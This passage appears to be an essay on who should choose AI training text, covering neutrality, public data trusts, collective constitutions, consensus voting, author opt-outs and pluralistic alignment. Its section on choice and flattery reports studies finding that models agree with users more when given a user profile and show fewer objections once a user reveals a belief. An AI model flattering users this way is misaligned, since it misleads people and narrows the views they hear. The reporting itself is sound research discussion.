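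Khoo's argument was about people who deliberately flood public debate. An assistant that answers a private question about ageing parents doesn't interrupt anyone. Extending the argument to training text would require showing that popular assistants stop people from encountering minority views. The evidence so far is more about how varied models' answers are than about how that variety affects readers.

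The obvious reply to Khoo is that states have their own views to promote. The US order lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as parts of a destructive ideology. Many scholars regard these as subjects for research, so declaring them dogma favours one side. A later administration could use the same right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" against views that the order's supporters hold, since officials decide what counts as ideology.

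This reply is weaker against rules that don't regulate content. A government could require companies to label bots, limit the number of accounts one person may automate, or make developers list their sources, as the EU does. Such rules might still burden small companies more than large ones, and a hostile government could enforce them selectively, but they do not require officials to decide which opinions a model may express. Khoo's argument, which depends on the marketplace working properly, supports such rules better than it supports a list of approved values.

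### Whether anyone could choose neutrally

Fisher and colleagues argue that no developer, curator or official can choose texts neutrally. If they are right, it matters more who does the choosing. They point out that the midpoint between left and right is still a political position, and that declining to act favours whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. It would also be impossible to verify that a choice was neutral, because the consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know another person's intentions.

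These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but they do not make every choice equally partial. Fisher and colleagues agree, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They also mention a more modest ideal that may be achievable, in which the reasons for a decision do not assume that one way of life is better than another. A developer can meet this standard when removing a thousand copies of the same advertisement, but not when removing every page about polygamy on the grounds that polygamy is immoral.

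They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. A model asked about a ban on cars could refuse to answer, offer a related fact, set out all the reasonable views, or take a side and label its bias. Developers could also make the model treat every user alike, let it mirror each user's opinions, publish the system's biases, or offer many different systems. Each approach has a drawback. For instance, a related fact may seem to endorse the status quo, and setting out all reasonable views requires someone to decide which are reasonable.

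Fisher and colleagues' own test shows how hard it is to avoid that decision. They wanted models to present several views on political questions but to answer plainly when asked about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration. GPT-4o set out several views on 99.3 percent of political questions and answered 64.6 percent of the questions about rights plainly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 68.8 percent of the questions about rights, which counted against it. Most people would probably agree that the right not to be a slave needs no opposing view. But the researchers drew that line themselves, as they say openly, and some governments would draw it elsewhere. (The models are old, and GPT-4o did the labelling, with 75 percent agreement in a small human check.)

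A more modest demand is that whoever chooses the texts should disclose their choices. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label", modelled on food labels, which would describe a system's leanings on several dimensions and the likely sources of those leanings, such as its training data and the people who rated its answers. Different countries would have separate labels, because the same answer can be moderate in one and radical in another. Fisher and colleagues leave open who should decide what goes on the label.

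Disclosure has limits. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when they knew about the bias. Companies regard their data as a trade secret, and a published filter is easier for campaigners to get around. A label for the whole system would not cover most everyday norms, such as what children owe their parents.

Most of what outsiders know about models and their training texts comes from cases where developers published the texts. Xu and colleagues could compare only two of their eight models with the exact corpus used to train them. Ceron and colleagues had to choose from the few models with open training data, and they argue that governments should enforce such openness.

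## Giving the choice to the public, to authors or to users

If developers published their corpora, outsiders could see what was in them, but developers would still choose the texts. Other proposals would give that choice to the public, to the people who wrote the texts, or to the people who use the models. Researchers have tried parts of all three, but most of these trials changed a model's rules or its answers, not its pre-training text.

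### A public data trust

A trust is a legal arrangement in which a board manages property for other people's benefit. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, proposed a national trust that would hold training data on the public's behalf. They argue that a body controlling most of the useful text could bargain with developers, while an individual author cannot, because a developer loses almost nothing if one person withdraws their posts.

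The trust would first collect text from the web, within copyright and privacy law. It would invite users of sites that forbid scraping to opt in. A panel of experts from several disciplines, with explicit representation of marginalised communities, would then decide what to exclude and record its reasons. Commercial developers would license the collection for a share of their revenue, and some of that money could support artists and other contributors. The law could require developers to take part, or the trust could award a label like the Fair Trade mark and hope that customers look for it.

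The trust would also have to check that developers used its data and nothing else. Chan and colleagues suggest planting secret pairs of prompts and responses in the data. Given those prompts, a model trained on the data should give the planted responses, and other models almost never would. To detect additional data, the trust would ask for copies of the model saved at successive points in training, then rerun the training between some of them to see whether its own data produces the later copy. The researchers do not yet know whether planted responses can be hidden from developers, and rerunning the training would be expensive.

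Under this plan, trustees who report to the legislature would choose the texts, without a public vote. Chan and colleagues worry that companies could corrupt the trustees, or that a government could press them to remove politically inconvenient facts. They suggest central banks as a model of independence, and royalties as income that no minister controls. But an independent board would still have to decide how often each side of a dispute should appear in the training data, and the proposal has no rule for that.

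### Rules chosen by the public

The best-known trial of public choice is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which Anthropic ran with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography, excluding people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used the website Polis to agree, disagree or pass on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and they could add their own statements after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

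The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. They took the ones with the broadest support until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic was using at the time. They reworded each as an instruction for choosing between two answers. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in whether they used the public's constitution or Anthropic's.

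About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent), and raters found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. On harmlessness, the model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 points higher on the Elo scale used for chess players, enough to win about 53 percent of comparisons. (A table in the paper labels the same score "harmfulness", so it is uncertain which model did better.)

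The public's model, whose rules were written by a representative group of Americans, was less likely than the other model to repeat Americans' opinions. It matched the survey answers of every US political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion.

Participants chose principles but never saw any training documents, and both models were pre-trained on the same text. A rule such as "be as unbiased as possible" does not specify how many documents on each side of a question to include in the training data.

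### Protecting minorities in a vote

If models repeat majority norms, letting a majority choose the texts could make the problem worse. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes this objection to the Polis experiment, calling the experiment "a kind of rule by the majority". The objection is only partly fair, because a simple majority was not enough to get a statement into the constitution.

Huang and colleagues ranked statements by group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into groups that voted alike, and found two. A statement's score is the product of its approval rates in the groups:

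GAC(*s*) = Π P(agree | *g*, *s*), over all groups *g*.

Suppose one group has 70 percent of the voters and the other has 30 percent. If 95 percent of the larger group and 30 percent of the smaller one approve of a statement, it has 75.5 percent approval overall but a consensus score of 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29. If 70 percent of each group approves of a statement, it has less approval overall but scores 0.49. The cut-off in the experiment was about 0.72, which a statement reaches if 85 percent of each group approves of it.

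This method lets the smaller group block the larger group's rules but does not help it pass its own. A statement with 95 percent approval in the smaller group and 30 percent in the larger one also scores 0.29. Only minorities that the software identifies can block rules this way. Twenty people with an unusual religious practice would probably be spread across the two large groups, where their objections would hardly change the averages. The experiment was also a weak test of the method, because participants agreed about most statements.

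### Counting near-copies once

Another problem with votes is that entering near-duplicates of a candidate can change the result. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, a voting rule is independent of clones if it prevents this. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the usual way of tuning a model on comparisons does not meet this standard.

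In a hypothetical example, 20 raters compare three answers to a family with an ageing father: hire a carer, take him in, or find a care home. Twelve prefer the carer to taking him in, 12 prefer the carer to the care home, and 15 prefer taking him in to the care home. The usual reward model, the program that scores answers during tuning, ranks them by average win rate. This is the share of comparisons an answer wins, averaged over its rivals.

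| Answer | Three answers | With a second care-home answer | With the two care-home answers sharing one weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a carer | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Take him in | 57.5% | 63.3% | 57.5% |

Hiring a carer ranks first until someone adds a reworded copy of the care-home answer. Taking the father in then moves into first place, although no rater has changed their mind, because it does especially well against care homes and is now compared with two of them. If the two copies share the weight of one answer, the original order returns.

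Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the set. In one example, three answers have weights of 37.5, 25 and 37.5 percent. When they add a near-copy of the third, the copy and the original together have 42 percent, whereas a simple count would give them half. They prove that with this weighting, adding a sufficiently close copy hardly changes the scores.

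They also tested their method on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate three types of rater. Adding near-copies changed the best-scoring topic from romance to art under the usual method, but scores stayed about the same under theirs. They draw no conclusion about how common such copies are in practice.

Their method applies to answers that raters compare, and it would be harder to use on a training corpus. In an election, officials can merge duplicate candidates without discarding anyone's ballot, because candidates and ballots are separate. Huang and colleagues did this by hand when they combined similar statements. A web page resembles both a candidate and a ballot, because a model can learn from it and it is also evidence that somebody holds a view. If 1,000 people independently write that children should look after their parents, merging their posts discards nearly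 all of that evidence. But if one person writes it 1,000 times, the posts need to be merged so that person doesn't outvote everyone else. A developer would have to know who wrote each text to treat the two cases differently.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average of even two people's preferences from such comparisons, however many they make. The public could choose a fairer way of counting, but it would not remove people's disagreements.

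### Opting out

Authors have a different claim, since the texts are their work. Their main way to refuse at present is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should not fetch, but crawlers can ignore it.

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains that had supplied widely used training corpora. Within a year, new restrictions had closed off about 5 percent of the text in one corpus, C4, and at least 28 percent of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Sites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4. Refusing became easier in July 2025, when Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers.

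When sites opt out of crawling, the mix of views in the remaining text can change. A newspaper that sells subscriptions has a reason to keep crawlers out, while a campaign group has a reason to let them in to spread its message. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 documents say grown children should take in their ageing parents, and the other 300 disagree. If half of the first group but only a tenth of the second are on sites that opt out, 350 remain on one side and 270 on the other. Support in the corpus falls from 70 to 56 percent, although nobody's opinion has changed. The mix stays the same only if both sides opt out at the same rate, and nobody coordinates their decisions to make that happen.

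The choice also belongs to whoever runs the site. A person who posts on a carers' forum cannot decide separately whether their own posts are used for training.

### Whether consent to post is consent to be repeated

Some platforms sell access instead of refusing it. When Reddit prepared to list its shares in early 2024, it told investors that it had signed data licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. It made deals with Google and OpenAI that year. Under Reddit's terms, users own their posts but give the company a permanent, transferable licence to use them, so it did not need to ask them. When Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions, announced an agreement with OpenAI in May 2024, some users tried to delete or deface their answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended accounts.

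These users had accepted the terms of service, but Chan and colleagues doubt that accepting such terms is meaningful consent, because they are so long and obscure that many people skip them. Even a user who read them all in 2015 could hardly have foreseen a chatbot. Someone who posts on a forum expects strangers to read the post, quote it and argue with it. But a person who gets the same advice from an assistant cannot reply to its author, and may not realise that it began as one carer's opinion.

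On the other hand, people routinely pick up norms from strangers without permission. Copyright covers a writer's wording but not their opinions, such as the view that children should look after their parents. A writer could rightly object if a model reproduced their story about their mother's dementia, but they have a much weaker complaint if the story only makes the model slightly more likely to recommend patience.

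Consent matters a good deal for privacy and payment, but it does little to settle which norms a model should repeat. Authors who consent can be just as unrepresentative as those who don't. The people whom a norm affects most, such as a father who would rather not move in with his daughter, may never have written anything online. Consent can also conflict with representativeness. To make their trust's collection more complete, Chan and colleagues consider a law that would transfer users' data from the platforms to the trust, whether or not each user agreed.

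### Communities as custodians

A community can sometimes influence training text in ways that a single author cannot. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan from BigScience, an international research project that trained a multilingual model called BLOOM. It proposes that organisations in different countries host collections of text under local law and on terms that respect the rights of the people who supplied them. Developers would ask the hosts for access, and a stewardship body would draw up the agreements between them. In practice, BigScience's participants nominated and documented sources for a corpus in 46 human languages. These sources supplied 62 percent of the text, and a filtered web crawl supplied the rest. This is one of the few cases in which people outside a company chose much of a large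 model's training text.

Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data from or about them. It treats a language or a traditional story as belonging to the community, so one member's consent is not enough to release it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, followed this principle when it set out to build speech recognition for the Māori language. Volunteers recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, and the broadcaster keeps the recordings under a licence that requires any use to benefit Māori people.

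Custodians of a community's texts can also distort the record. If a religious community's leaders decide which of its texts a model is trained on, the training data may leave out what women who left the community wrote about it. This would protect the community from an outside majority but give its own majority power over its dissenters.

Attribution-based control would let the owners of a source decide, even after training, which answers it may support, and let users decide which sources to rely on. In an ordinary model, training blends all the texts together, and removing one properly requires retraining the model. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, offers some of this control. Each data owner trains a separate module on private text, and the module can later be left out. A hospital or newspaper could take part, but a single forum user has far too little text to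 train a module.

### Three ways to serve users who disagree

People may not have to agree on a single mix of training texts if each user can choose which views the model presents. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a model could do when people disagree. The table applies them to a ban on cars in city centres.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | What someone must decide |
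|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all the reasonable views on the ban | Which views are reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective it is given, such as a shopkeeper's | Which perspectives to allow |
| Distributional | Supports the ban in 70 percent of its answers if 70 percent of a population does | Which population to match |

An Overton model can create false balance by giving a fringe view as much space as a well-supported one. A steerable model can fall back on a stereotype of the group it is asked to represent, such as shopkeepers. A distributional model expresses common views more often even if they are harmful, and a person who asks it only once gets one view at random. It is best suited to tasks such as predicting survey results. Jo notes that few researchers have tried to train a model to match people's values in this way.

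A model that matches a population overall can also be badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 80 percent prefer option A, and in the other 20 percent do. A model that swaps the two figures is wrong about both groups by 60 points, yet it matches the population perfectly, because half of all people prefer A either way. Of the 70 works they reviewed on pluralism and related subjects, only 29 specified both what the model should do and which real people's views would show whether it had succeeded.

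Of the three kinds of pluralism, only the distributional kind requires a model to learn the right proportions of views. The other two require enough training text to present each view well, and beyond that point it matters much less which view is more common. Letting users choose would therefore remove part of the dispute about each view's share of the text, provided that models can present the views they have learned.

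### How well models present several views

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 Americans for their opinions on 60 contested questions and grouped them by which of one another's statements they agreed with. Participants also rated how well eight models' answers represented their own view. An answer counted as covering a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5. A question about gun control produced six views. An answer that covered only the most common view, held by about 61 percent of people, and a mixed position held by 5 percent would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighted by how many people hold each view, it would score 0.66.

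The models' average scores were between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. Pooling the best answers from all eight raised the score only to 0.69, so users who consulted every model would still miss nearly a third of the views.

The weighted scores are more surprising, because seven of the eight models scored below 0.52, which is what a model would have scored by satisfying only the largest group on every question. If models simply spoke for the majority, they should have scored at least that much. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups may vary more, which makes the threshold harder to reach. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, are also now old.

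Balanced answers did well with both political sides in a larger and more recent study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The study had 7,434 Americans rate answers to politically charged questions on 20 issues. Some answers argued for one side. The balanced ones gave a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged reasonable disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated answers that took their own side about 0.75 and answers that took the other side less than 0.5. Balanced answers got 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal one, so including the opponents' case lowered approval only slightly. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers got 0.60 from the more conservative side and 0.72 from the more liberal one.

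The study measured whether people liked the answers, not whether they learned from them. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying there were not two sides to consider. But the result weakens the commercial excuse for one-sided answers, because most people apparently don't insist on hearing only their own view.

### How well models follow a requested view

Steering is simple but not always reliable. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) found that Phi-4 and Claude 4 responded only weakly to requests to express more or less of a value, while Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 responded more consistently.

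Training may be part of the cause. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) took models that could argue from either side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual freedom against loyalty to a group, and trained them to favour one side. The models soon chose that side by default on nearly every new question. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when explicitly told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which of two answers matched the view in the prompt, rather than because they refused. Training them only to recognise the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and left their default mostly unchanged.

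Their training was deliberately one-sided, unlike the mixture that companies use, so it does not show how much ability commercial models have lost. But it does mean that a user's freedom to choose a view depends on developers' earlier choices. Dierking and colleagues also describe a way to train a model towards a target share for each perspective, though someone would have to choose those shares.

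### Choice and flattery

A user who asks for the case against a car ban has chosen to hear that side. Most personalisation happens without such a choice, as when an assistant has noted from earlier chats that a user loves driving and then finds fault with the ban.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how often models agreed with users when they should not have. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised this rate by about 7 percentage points, and the rate rose in all 14 models tested. The effect was smaller when a long conversation came between the profile and the question. Without a profile, conversation that revealed something about the user raised the rate by about 2 points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked stored profiles to more agreement, though not in every model. The profiles made no difference in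 Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was bad at compiling them.

Flattery also reduces the range of views a user sees. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the claims people made in online discussions, and found that models covered fewer of those claims once a user had revealed a belief. Users who reveal a belief may therefore be less likely to hear objections to it.

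*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found, as its title indicates, that personalisation made models more emotionally accommodating, but that its effect on their independence of judgement depended on the role they were playing. A developer could avoid using stored profiles to answer contested questions and let users ask openly for a perspective. That would preserve users' choice and remove much of the flattery, though users who enjoy being agreed with might prefer a competitor's product.

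### Texts about abortion

Abortion shows how differently the public, authors and users would decide which texts a model should see most often. In a 2024 Pew survey, 63 percent of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases, and 36 percent said it should be illegal in all or most cases.

A public data trust could give the two sides of the abortion debate 63 and 36 percent of the relevant text, give them half each, or keep the web's proportions, and the survey does not show which is fair. A trust in another country would start from different figures, even if people there used the same model. A vote in the style of the Polis experiment would avoid choosing proportions. If 95 percent of one side and 5 percent of the other approved a rule that favoured legal abortion, its consensus score would be 0.05, and a rule against abortion would score no higher. Only rules about how to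 answer, such as presenting both positions fairly, would have a chance of passing.

If authors decided whether their writing could be used for training, the corpus would probably fill up with advocacy. Churches and campaign groups on both sides of the abortion debate would gladly supply their arguments, because they want people to read them. A woman who described her own abortion on a forum has good reason to refuse, especially where abortion is illegal. Her refusal deserves respect, but a model would then learn more from people who argue about abortion than from people who have had to decide whether to have one.

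Users would need a model trained on enough text from each side to put both cases well. In Stray and colleagues' study, conservatives' approval of balanced answers about abortion was 26 percent lower than their approval of answers on their own side. A drop like that might tempt a company to tell each user what they already believe. Many people will also ask about abortion without mentioning any view, and user choice doesn't settle what they should be told. A publicly agreed rule could require the model to give both cases unless the user asks for one. Someone would still have to make sure that the corpus contained good versions of both, including accounts from people who had agreed to share them.
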